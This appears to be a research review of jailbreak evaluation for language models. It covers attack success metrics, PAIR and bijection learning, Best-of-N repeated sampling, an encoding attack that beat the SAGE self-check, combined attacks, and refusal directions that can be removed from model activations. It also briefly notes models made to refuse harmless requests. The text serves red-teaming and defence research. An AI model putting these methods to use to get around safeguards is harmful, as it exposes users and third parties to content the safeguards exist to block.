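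This happened partly because the list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes. At least 49 of the model's 102 supposed successes were refusals that used curly ones.

The most successful attack again differed between targets when the language model judged the replies. On Mistral-7B, hypothetical framing succeeded with 94% of prompts and obfuscation with 72%, while on Llama-3-8B hypothetical framing succeeded with 18% and obfuscation with 64%. These percentages are provisional and include replies that the judge rated only partly harmful. It rated just 7.1% of the replies to obfuscated prompts fully harmful. The judge was also one of the seven models tested, and in a first check, a non-expert reader found much less harm than the judge did.

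### Settings within one attack

Reported scores can differ widely even for the same attack on the same model. Liu and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 66% for AutoDAN on Llama-2, while Mazeika and colleagues measured between 0.5% and 2.8% across three sizes of the model. The two teams used different requests and different judges, so it is unclear from the figures alone what caused the gap.

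An attack's own settings can also change its score a great deal. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) object that researchers usually publish the result for one setting, often the best. They propose a Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) to show how typical that result is of the attack family:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

The VSM is 0 if every setting works equally well, and approaches 1 if one setting works and many others fail. The paper also reports union coverage across all the settings.

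Their first case is PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt after each refusal. They gave the attacker model three different sets of instructions and let it make one, two or three attempts (rounds). They tested all nine combinations on 100 HarmBench behaviours. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Mistral-7B.

| Instructions to the attacker | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
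|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Appeal to authority | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best setting reached 69% and the mean of all nine was 39.7%, so

VSM = (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425

Union coverage was 88%. Measured robustness was therefore 31% against the best setting and 12% against the whole set.

The value of 0.425, however, reflects changes in both the attacker's instructions, which determine what kind of prompt it writes, and the number of rounds, which limits its attempts. An attacker allowed three rounds has no reason to stop after one, so including the one-round results makes the mean misleadingly low for that attacker. With three rounds throughout, the mean is 59% and the VSM is only 0.14. The VSM is 0.15 with two rounds and 0.17 with one. In this case, the score depends much more on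 the number of rounds than on the choice of instructions.

### A best setting that encodes nothing

The second case in the same study uses bijection learning, an attack from *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024). The attacker invents a random code that replaces letters with other letters or numbers, teaches it to the target through worked examples, then sends the harmful request in that code. The target replies in the same code, and the attacker decodes the answer.

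The dispersion setting is the number of letters that the code changes, from 0 to 26. Huang and colleagues varied it on two of the smaller Claude and GPT models and found that the attack worked best at intermediate values. The models recognised and refused the request when few letters were changed, but when nearly all were changed, they could not follow the code and wrote nonsense.

Maple and colleagues tested 36 attack settings, combining six levels of dispersion with six numbers of teaching examples. On Mistral-7B, the best setting had a success rate of 81%, the mean across settings was 15.9%, and the VSM was 0.803. For each of the 100 behaviours, at least one setting succeeded.

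The study labels its settings by the number of letters left unchanged, and the setting that scored 81% leaves all 26 unchanged. Huang and colleagues note that a code that changes no letters (zero dispersion) is the same as plain text. The model therefore received the request in ordinary English, after an introduction to an invented language and one example, so the 81% does not measure what the attack's name suggests. The other results fit this reading. No setting that changed at least half the letters and gave at least two examples scored above 2%, as one would expect from a small model that cannot follow the code.

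Mazeika and colleagues found that Mistral-7B answered 46% of the requests on the full HarmBench list with no attack at all. The remaining 35 points could come from the conversation around the request, but some may come from a difference in judging. A quarter of HarmBench consists of requests for copyrighted text. Mazeika and colleagues count those as successes only if the model reproduces the text, which happened for 7% of plain requests. Maple and colleagues mention only HarmBench's general classifier, which counts a clear attempt as a success. If every copyright request counted as a success, the rate for plain requests would rise from 46% to about 70%. Sending the same 100 requests without the surrounding conversation, and using the same judge, would show how much that conversation adds.

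Separating the plain-text settings from the rest changes both summary figures. The six settings without encoding have a mean ASR of 65.7% and a VSM of 0.19. The 30 that encode something have a best ASR of 28%, a mean of 6% and a VSM of 0.79. The VSM thus depends on which settings the researcher includes, and adding settings that never work raises it without changing the attack. Comparing two attacks by VSM therefore requires choosing their settings in a comparable way.

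Encoding did help on Llama-3.1-8B, which refuses more often. The plain-text settings together elicited 31 of the 100 behaviours from it, and the encoded settings elicited another 12. The encoded settings added five on Mistral-7B and two on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

### Variety or more attempts?

Maple and colleagues infer that settings complement each other when several together break more behaviours than the best one alone. But using several settings also means more attempts. In PAIR, one set of instructions with three rounds allows three prompts per behaviour, while all three sets allow nine. Repeating the best set three times might also have raised the ASR.

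The published figures leave room for either explanation. If every behaviour had the same 69% chance of breaking in each run, three independent runs with the best instructions would break

1 − 0.31³ = 97%

If instead the same 69 behaviours broke every time, three runs would still break 69%. The observed union of 88% lies between these extremes.

Comparing the union with chance helps only a little. With one round, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of behaviours. If their successes were independent, the union would be

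1 − (0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76) = 49%

The actual figure was 48%. This could mean that most attempts succeeded or failed by chance. It could also mean that some behaviours were easier than others, which increases overlap, while the different instructions suited different behaviours, which reduces it.

The bijection results show that combining attacks can break many more behaviours even when the attacks are similar. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best plain-text setting broke 52% of behaviours. All six plain-text settings together broke 83%, though they differ only in the number of teaching examples before an unencoded request. This 31-point gain is larger than the 19 points PAIR gained on Mistral-7B from three different styles of argument.

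A comparison at equal budget would separate the two explanations:

1. Find the best setting on one half of the behaviours, so that a lucky result does not decide the choice.
2. On the other half, run that setting n times with fresh randomness and calculate the union coverage.
3. On the same behaviours, run n different settings once each, with the same total number of queries or tokens.
4. Subtract the first union from the second.

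A positive difference is the part of the gain that comes from variety, while a difference close to zero means that the extra attempts explain the gain. Giving both sides the same number of attempts also gives the judge the same number of chances to raise a false alarm on each. False alarms may have contributed to the 100% union on Mistral-7B, which allowed 36 attempts per behaviour.

Huang and colleagues tested 11 older encodings, including Morse code and Base64, and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. On 50 AdvBench requests to Claude 3 Opus, the 11 encodings together broke none. Bijection learning broke 94% with six attempts per request, and people checked the successes. Bijection learning used fewer attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. Here, repeated draws from one strong method did far better than a wider collection of weak ones. The GPT-4o result is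 harder to interpret because bijection learning had more attempts. It broke 66% with 39 attempts, while the older encodings broke 18% with 11.

### The same attack on a model with different instructions

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model a system prompt, standing instructions that set its role and manner. Most jailbreak tests use a single default configuration. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters. "Operational state" is their term for the condition that earlier context, such as a system prompt, creates in a model.

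The researchers first used PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA, which uses the target's output probabilities, to generate attacks on 50 AdvBench requests against seven open models in their default state. They then sent the same prompts again after giving each model one of five personality descriptions, such as conscientious or agreeable. None of the descriptions mentioned safety, and none made any model comply with a plain harmful request. The researchers also turned off the randomness in the replies, so sampling could not explain a changed result.

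The largest change was on Llama-2-7B, where the conscientious personality raised LAA's attack success rate from 2% to 58%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the agreeable personality lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 54% to 2%. No personality made models safer or less safe across all attacks and models. For example, the conscientious personality had no effect on AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-2-7B, or on LAA's on the larger Llama-2-13B.

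For 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the attack success rate (ASR). This count overstates how general the effect is, because each combination was tested with five personalities and one extra success with any of them counted as a rise. The rise was at least ten points in seven combinations, and more than 14 points in only two. But in several others, the default ASR was already above 80%, which left little room for an increase.

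Park and colleagues suggest reporting how stable the ASR is, using

stability = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the ASR across states)

with the ASR written as a number between 0 and 1. Under LAA, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same default ASR, 88% and 90%. Across the personalities, the first model ranged from 72% to 84% and the second from 38% to 86%. Their stability scores were 0.88 and 0.62.

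Personality descriptions are an artificial test, so the researchers also tried 15 role prompts that people had shared online for everyday work. All 15 raised LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B, which was 2% with the default prompt. The new rates ranged from 10% for an executive assistant to 86% for a creative writing coach. On Llama-2-13B, where the default rate was 14%, they ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor.

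The most dramatic result did not hold for other lists of requests. On both MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, LAA's ASR on Llama-2-7B was 0% in the default state and with every personality. Park and colleagues used a simpler judge for those lists, which checks for refusal phrases, but ASR on AdvBench still rose from 2% to 56% under the same judge, so the difference must come from the requests or the attack prompts generated for them. Other models' scores did change on the additional lists. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR on JailbreakBench fell from 90% in the default state to 60% with the extraverted personality.

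Turning off randomness also made the gap on Llama-2-7B look larger than it would be in ordinary use. With LAA's original randomness setting, the default ASR rose from 2% to 20%, and the differences between personalities became smaller. For AutoDAN, by contrast, results were nearly equal across personalities when randomness was off and differed more when it was on.

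## What do repeated and combined attempts show that single attempts miss?

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and harmful help on the next. An attacker who can try N times needs only one success and gets the most harmful of the N replies. Many reports instead give the average success rate per attempt, which describes an attacker who tries once.

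The gap between the two figures depends on how the successes are spread over the behaviours. Take a test with 100 behaviours in which 1% of attempts succeed. If every behaviour has the same 1% chance on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts on each break

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

of the behaviours. If the target instead always fails on one behaviour and never on the other 99, the average is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts break only 1%. In between, if half the behaviours have a 2% chance and the rest have none, 100 attempts break 43%. For a given average, an even spread produces the most broken behaviours, so an average of 1% is compatible with anything from 1% to 63%.

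*Depth, Not Breadth* tested different defences on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, with 100 attempts on each of 100 HarmBench behaviours. A self-check, in which the target examines each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of attempts, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Individual attempts therefore succeeded almost 20 times as often against the classifier. But over 100 attempts per behaviour, at least one attempt succeeded for 12 behaviours against the self-check and ten against the classifier, a difference too small to rank the two defences.

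A defence can also lower an attack's average success rate but barely hinder an attacker who keeps trying. SemanticSmooth paraphrases a request several times and takes a vote on the replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut an attack's success rate per attempt from 50% to 33%, but the share of behaviours elicited within 100 attempts fell only from 95% to 93%.

### Estimating success over N attempts

Suppose a tester has stored M attempts on one behaviour, of which k succeeded. The probability that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

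1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 100 stored attempts, two successes and a budget of ten, this gives

1 − C(98, 10) / C(100, 10) = 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99) = 19%

The average over all behaviours is the ASR for N attempts, written ASR(N) below. One set of stored attempts is enough to compute ASR(N) for every N up to M.

The estimate is least stable at N = M, where one success is enough to count a behaviour as fully broken. In one experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*, about 22 of 10,000 attempts succeeded, and 15 behaviours were broken at least once. When the researchers repeated the experiment, only eight were.

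The formula describes an attacker's chances only if the stored attempts are different, and the same researchers found that some of theirs were not. One of their attacks always produced the same prompt for a given request, and they had turned off the randomness in the target's replies, so the 100 attempts were one attempt repeated, apart from tiny numerical differences in the computation. They turned the randomness on and reran all the main experiments.

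They now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each behaviour by N and reporting the median. In their repaired experiments, the median was between 0.97 and 1. A filter that blocks a prompt returns the same refusal every time, so a low value can be harmless. A high value doesn't prove that the attempts were independent, since a target can word the same refusal in many ways.

### Predicting the result of a larger budget

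The formula cannot go beyond the M attempts that a tester has paid for. Hughes and colleagues tried to do so in 2024 by fitting a curve to their Best-of-N results:

−log ASR(N) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that differ between targets. Using the first 1,000 attempts, the curve predicted the ASR after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were too low for targets that ended with a high ASR. The curve describes a pattern in the data but doesn't explain why it occurs.

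Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar curve from the differences between behaviours. They assume that each behaviour has its own fixed chance of breaking per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of behaviours still unbroken is then about

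1 − ASR(N) ≈ c × N^(−α)

where c depends on α and β. A small α means that many behaviours have a chance close to zero, so the unbroken share shrinks slowly. Suppose 100 attempts leave 40% of behaviours unbroken. With α = 0.4, 1,000 attempts would leave 16%, while with α = 0.2 they would leave 25%.

To make a prediction, Feng and colleagues run n attempts on each behaviour, estimate α from the numbers of successes and calculate

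ASR(N) = 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] × (n / N)^α

They compared this with a simpler method that takes each behaviour's observed success rate as its true chance. The simpler method treats a behaviour with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable, so its predictions are too low. Across 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge, the average error in predicting the results of 1,000 attempts from 100 was 12.0 points for the simpler method and 1.7 for theirs.

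The number of attempts also changed which attack looked stronger. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attacker trained to write suffixes did better than random misspellings on a single attempt, but the misspellings had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the misspellings had succeeded on 93% of behaviours and the trained attacker on 75%.

These predictions are for the attack success rate (ASR) as scored by a particular judge, including any responses the judge wrongly counts as successes. For random misspellings on Llama-3.1-8B, the measured ASR after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with another. That gap is several times the method's average prediction error.

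The Beta distribution also implies that no behaviour is completely safe, so the predicted ASR approaches 100% as N grows. *Depth, Not Breadth* tried a version that allows for unbreakable behaviours. For one attack on three defended models, it gave 55%, 19% and 9% at 100 attempts, but the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. The paper drew no conclusion about larger budgets. It fitted the curve by a different method from Feng's, so the mismatch doesn't refute the original, but it is a good reason to check that a fitted curve reproduces the measured results before extending it.

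### More replies or better prompts?

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, asked how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of computation between improving a prompt and collecting more replies to it. Attacks such as GCG usually use almost all their computation to improve the prompt, then test it by generating a single reply with randomness off, even though one step of GCG's search takes about as much computation as generating 90 replies.

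Sampling many replies raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same computation, or matched the original rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation. The table gives the share of 100 HarmBench behaviours that GCG elicited from four small open models, two of which had extra safety training.

| Target | One reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
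| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% |
| Llama-2-7B with deeper alignment | 6% | 37% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama-3.1-8B after one reply but less safe after 50. Beyer and colleagues suggest that Gemma is more prone to rare but severe failures.

More replies also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Two people graded 400 replies that the judge had flagged as successes. They confirmed 59% of those from single-reply tests, and 54% of those from larger tests in which the judge had flagged only one reply. Correcting for these errors lowered the 50-reply figures for Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B only to 70% and 62%, because most broken behaviours had several flagged replies. The corrected figures could still be too high, because the correction assumes that errors on the same behaviour are independent, and a judge that wrongly flags one reply may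 well wrongly flag similar ones.

The study also gives evidence on whether attack algorithms find better prompts or just make more attempts. Of the five algorithms tested, only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved its prompts during the search. Even GCG's search mostly reduced refusals, without making the remaining answers more harmful. Repeating plain requests was a strong attack on its own. They succeeded on about 12% of behaviours when sent once to Llama-3.1-8B, and on more than 60% when sent 1,000 times. All four targets had fewer than ten billion parameters, so the best division of effort between improving prompts and repeating them may differ for larger models.

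Randomness can also make a reported jailbreak hard to reproduce. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful Best-of-N prompts again, the prompts worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who tried a reported prompt once on Gemini would usually see a refusal. At that rate, ten attempts would all fail about 20% of the time.

### Repeating an attack that rarely works

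The main experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026) combined repeated sampling with a published encoding that turns each request into one fixed prompt. The defence was SAGE, a self-check that adds instructions for the target to look for harm before it answers. SAGE's developers report that it stops 99% of attacks on average. The table gives the share of 100 behaviours broken.

| Target | Encoding, one attempt | Random misspellings, 100 attempts | Encoding, 100 attempts | The same, usable detail only |
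|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 3% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 0% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0% | 15% | 1% |

SAGE blocked the encoding when it was sent once and also blocked Best-of-N's misspellings, but it did not block the encoding when it was sent 100 times. This combination of encoding and repetition also succeeded on 22% of behaviours against a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B.

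The paper describes the combined result as 9 to 68 times the sum of its parts, but that sum counts only one attempt with the encoding, while the combination has 100. If the single-attempt rates in the table applied equally to every behaviour, 100 attempts would break about 99%, 83% and 20% of them. All three measured figures are lower, so repetition is enough to explain the large multiples. The encoding's effect is clearer when each method gets the same number of attempts. On Llama-3.1-8B, 100 attempts broke 67 behaviours with the encoding, seven with the plain request and three with misspellings.

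A language model graded every successful reply by its level of detail, and the last column of the table counts only behaviours with at least one reply specific enough to be useful. On Llama-3.1-8B, more than half the successful replies contained only placeholders, generic filler or a restatement of the task. The researchers say that a human grader following their rules would have called the restatements safe, so the 67% includes some false alarms. The stricter counts are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 13 to 28 behaviours for Llama, 3 to 13 for Qwen and 0 to 3 for Gemma.

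The researchers also disclosed that the figures in this table come from a first version of the encoding, which contained a programming error. They repeated the Llama experiment twice with a corrected version, which broke 61 and 59 behaviours instead of 67. This difference is small compared with the 60-behaviour gap between the encoded and plain requests.

### Why a self-check and a classifier fail differently

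The encoding changes the form of the request but sends the same prompt every time, whereas Best-of-N misspells the request differently on each attempt. To separate the effect of encoding from the effect of varying the prompt, the researchers also sent the plain request 100 times and encoded 100 different paraphrases of it. They ran the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE and with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that checks the prompt before it reaches the target. The table gives the number of behaviours broken out of 100.

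| Prompt | New prompt each time? | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | No | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random misspellings | Yes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Paraphrases | Yes | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Encoded request | No | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Encoded paraphrases | Yes | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Encoding the request raised the number broken under SAGE from seven to 67. Varying the encoded prompt then added seven more, a difference that could be due to chance. Under Llama Guard, varying the encoded prompt raised the number from 13 to 57, while encoding the paraphrases added only five, which could also be due to chance. A test that used only one fixed encoded prompt would have favoured Llama Guard, and one that used only misspellings would have favoured SAGE.

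Repeating a prompt helps an attacker little if the classifier gives the same verdict each time. Llama Guard blocked the encoded prompt all 100 times for 86 behaviours, passed it every time for ten and gave mixed verdicts for four. With SAGE, the target model produces the verdict and the answer in the same randomly sampled response, so each new attempt gives the attacker a new verdict as well as a new answer.

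To measure the effect of the target's randomness, the researchers turned it off and repeated the attack with the corrected encoding. On Llama-3.1-8B, the number of behaviours broken fell from 59 to 16 with SAGE, compared with 96 to 83 without a defence. With SelfDefend, which uses a separate model with no randomness, it fell from 21 to 13. SAGE also had the steepest fall on the other three targets, though on the 70-billion-parameter model its difference from SelfDefend could be due to chance.

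The researchers recommend screening requests in a separate step from answering them. They did not measure how much time and computation this would take, or how many harmless requests it would block.

Sending different prompts helps only if the differences affect the classifier. Misspellings and paraphrases each supplied about 100 distinct prompts per behaviour, but against Llama Guard the paraphrases succeeded on 52 behaviours and the misspellings on 16. When the classifier was WildGuard and capitals and spacing were standardised first, the misspellings succeeded on 78 and the paraphrases on 26. Judged by the number of distinct prompts, the two attacks would have looked equally varied in both tests.

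### Combining two changes in one prompt

An attacker can also combine techniques within a single prompt. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 simple ways of transforming a request, including translation, role play and fictional framing. A language model applied them two at a time, in both orders, for a total of 132 ordered pairs. The team used 520 AdvBench requests and three older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model.

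A pair of changes counted as successful if both were still recognisable in the final prompt and the pair had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than either change alone. Only 5% to 14% of pairs qualified, depending on the target, and no pair improved the ASR consistently on all three targets. Some changes made each other unrecognisable. For example, most pairs that began by obfuscating characters produced no prompt that kept both changes.

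Other pairs seemed to help only because one of the two changes was already strong. Fictional framing alone succeeded on 47% to 70% of requests, while most other changes succeeded on less than 20%. Adding fictional framing to a weaker change usually raised that change's success rate, but the pair still did worse than fictional framing alone.

The 5% to 14% range is a rough estimate. Bugnot and colleagues calculated each pair's ASR only from the prompts that kept both changes, but calculated each single change's ASR from all 520 requests, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. They also excluded about half the pairs because too few of their prompts kept both changes, and they counted any increase in ASR, however small, as an improvement.

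These results are compatible with the large gains from repetition because Bugnot and colleagues did not search over many versions of a pair, whereas Best-of-N tries a weak technique thousands of times. Hughes and colleagues found, for example, that many-shot jailbreaking alone broke only 6.3% of behaviours on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but adding it to Best-of-N raised the final attack success rate on that model by 20 percentage points.

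A combination of two attacks can be worth testing even if it succeeds less often than either attack alone, because it may elicit a behaviour that neither can elicit separately.

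## Why does a model resist one attack and yield to another?

A robustness test needs at least one attack for each weakness that jailbreaks exploit, so a few strong attacks would be enough if all jailbreaks exploited the same one. To find out whether they do, researchers have studied how models learn to refuse and what happens inside a model when an attack succeeds.

### Two failures of safety training

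Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations, one of which is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, it can ask the model to begin with an agreeing phrase. The instruction is harmless in itself, but a refusal is unlikely to follow such an opening.

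The other is mismatched generalisation. Models first learn from a huge range of text, and safety training covers much less of it. A model may therefore be able to follow a request in an unusual form, such as an encoding, without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

If competing objectives explain why an attack works, the attack should fail when its instructions don't conflict with refusing. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. Asking the model to open with agreement succeeded on seven requests, while asking it to open with a neutral greeting succeeded on two. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal succeeded on eight, and reversing those instructions succeeded on none. The numbers are small, but both differences are in the predicted direction.

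Mismatched generalisation predicts that an encoding attack will work only on models that can read the encoding, so a more capable model may be more vulnerable to it. The table shows the share of the 32 requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 encoding | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

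GPT-3.5 Turbo did not refuse most of the encoded requests. In 91% of cases its reply was unclear, usually because it could not follow the encoding. An attack's success rate is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(model can follow the prompt) × P(it does not refuse, given that it can)

A low score can come from either factor. If it comes from the first, the model may lose its resistance as it becomes more capable. Huang and colleagues' results fit this account, since the invented codes they tested worked best at intermediate difficulty.

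Claude v1.3's score of zero on role play has a different cause. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and it refused even a harmless request phrased as role play. That training did not protect it against the encoding.

The two explanations can also apply to a single attack. The Base64 attack in the table encoded the request and also asked for an encoded answer. When it encoded only the request, success fell to 9% on GPT-4 and to zero on Claude. Wei and colleagues infer that what the model has already written of its answer influences whether it refuses.

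They could not inspect the training of these commercial models, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to make the explanations more precise by classifying the domains of language that a model's training covered.

### How far does safety training reach?

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. On this view, safety training makes refusals more likely in familiar situations but leaves the model able to give harmful help. In tests on GPT-OSS-20B, one known attack technique alone had a reported success rate of 14.3%, and combining it with two others raised the rate to 71.4%. The paper concludes that training had covered the techniques separately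 but not in combination, and that combined prompts overload the model's safety reasoning.

The experiment is too small to establish this. Shida and colleagues wrote 70 requests in seven categories of harm, but the rates seem to count categories, not requests. The two rates equal one seventh and five sevenths, and the table lists one and five successful categories. A difference of four categories could be due to chance. The researchers also report results for only one of the techniques on its own, and one pair did as well as all three. They did not measure overload.

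Other studies have found mixed results from combining techniques. The strongest attack that Wei and colleagues tested on GPT-4 combined several simple techniques and succeeded on 94% of requests. But few of the pairs that Bugnot and colleagues tested did better than the more effective technique alone. Safety training that blocks two techniques separately can fail when they are used together, but combining them usually doesn't make the attack more effective.

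### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer a third explanation. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest | x, first token)

To give a harmful answer, a model has to begin one and then continue it. Training can make this unlikely by reducing only the probability that the model begins. Suppose training lowers that probability from 70% to 1% but leaves the probability of continuing at 90%. The model then gives a harmful answer 0.9% of the time, but 90% of the time if an attacker supplies the opening.

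Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the versions before safety training, token by token, along the same harmful answers. In both models, the two versions differed most over the first few tokens. Llama-2's chat version began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The version before safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% to 16% when the researchers made it begin with a refusal phrase, depending on the phrase.

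"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" suggests that the usual training methods encourage a shortcut, in which safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's response. People who write example answers do not start with harmful help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

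To test this explanation, they trained Llama-2 on answers that begin harmfully, for up to 100 tokens, and then turn into refusals. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changed sampling settings, the researchers' requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG suffix, the researchers' requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
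| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Deeper training almost eliminated the attack that supplies an opening, as the explanation predicts. GCG is also designed to elicit an agreeing opening, but on one list it still succeeded half as often as before, possibly because its suffix stays in the prompt and can influence later tokens too. Beyer and colleagues found that the Llama-2 model with deeper alignment also remained vulnerable to GCG when they sampled many replies.

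Later work supports the view that depth matters for supplied openings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of training that, between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer, suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. The three models trained this way also resisted supplied openings better.

Shallow training explains why a model continues a harmful answer once it has begun one, but not why putting the request in a story or encoding it gets the model to begin when the plain request does not.

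### A direction for refusal

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the point at which refusal fails. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction is a particular pattern of change in the numbers.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a pattern in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the average activations for 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones:

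r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They did this at many layers and token positions and kept the direction that controlled refusal best. To remove it, they subtracted from each activation x the part that lies along r:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In two dimensions, if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), then x′ is (0, 4).

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one would not list the health benefits of yoga. On Llama-2-7B, the effect of removing the direction depended on the system prompt. The attack success rate on 159 HarmBench behaviours was 80% without a system prompt but only 23% with the default one.

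Arditi and colleagues also examined how a GCG-style suffix affects this direction, though they analyzed only one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests activated the direction strongly, even with a random suffix attached. With the adversarial suffix, activation dropped to about the level for harmless requests, and the components that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

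Later studies found a more complicated structure. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of by subtracting averages. They found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with all λ_i ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the b_i are directions at right angles to each other. Being at right angles does not make two directions independent, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stay unaffected when the others are changed, and found several of those too.

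*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciles these findings. The researchers calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions with missing information. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect of raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together.

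Removing directions revealed differences that adding them had not. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals mostly disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests they should decline for reasons other than safety. The study compares kinds of refusal rather than kinds of attack, but it shows that two interventions can have the same effect on behaviour without acting on the same internal pattern.

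### Do different jailbreaks act on the same thing?

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found evidence that different jailbreaks share a common mechanism. The researchers applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on four open models. For each type that worked well, they calculated a jailbreak vector, the average difference between the model's activations with and without the jailbreak. They then reran 20 successful attacks of each type while subtracting one of these vectors from the activations.

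The test used only attacks that had already succeeded, so the starting success rate was 100%. Subtracting a jailbreak vector reduced the average to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left it at 57% to 71%. A vector from one type of attack usually blocked very different types as well. On the three models where GCG worked well enough to include, the vector from its gibberish suffixes blocked every attack in the test, including those that used role play. Adding a jailbreak vector to harmful requests produced jailbreaks 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

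Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models with three to eight billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt and predict whether the attack will succeed. On attack types included in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

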